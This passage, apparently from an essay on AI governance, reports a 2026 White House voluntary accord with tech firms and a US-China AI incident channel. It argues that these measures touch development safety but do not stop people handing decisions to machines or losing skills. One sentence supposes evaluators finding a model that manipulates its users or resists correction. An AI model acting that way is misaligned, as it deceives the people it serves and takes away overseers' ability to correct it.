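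On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The United States and China had meanwhile agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

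As reported, none of these agreements requires people to keep any particular decision. Evaluators inside a company might discover that a model manipulates its users or resists correction, which would help people keep control of it. A channel for incidents could prevent a crisis in which frightened governments hand more decisions to machines. But these benefits concern how safely and how fast companies build AI. The two lenders would still compete with the AI they already have, and each would earn more by dropping review.

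Slower development would give standards bodies, courts and parliaments time to catch up. It would do less to protect skills, which can fade even when a system isn't improving. In the earlier example of the doctor and the diagnostic system, taking decisions back became harder mainly because the doctor lost skill. A pause in development wouldn't have prevented that unless his hospital had used the time to make him practise.
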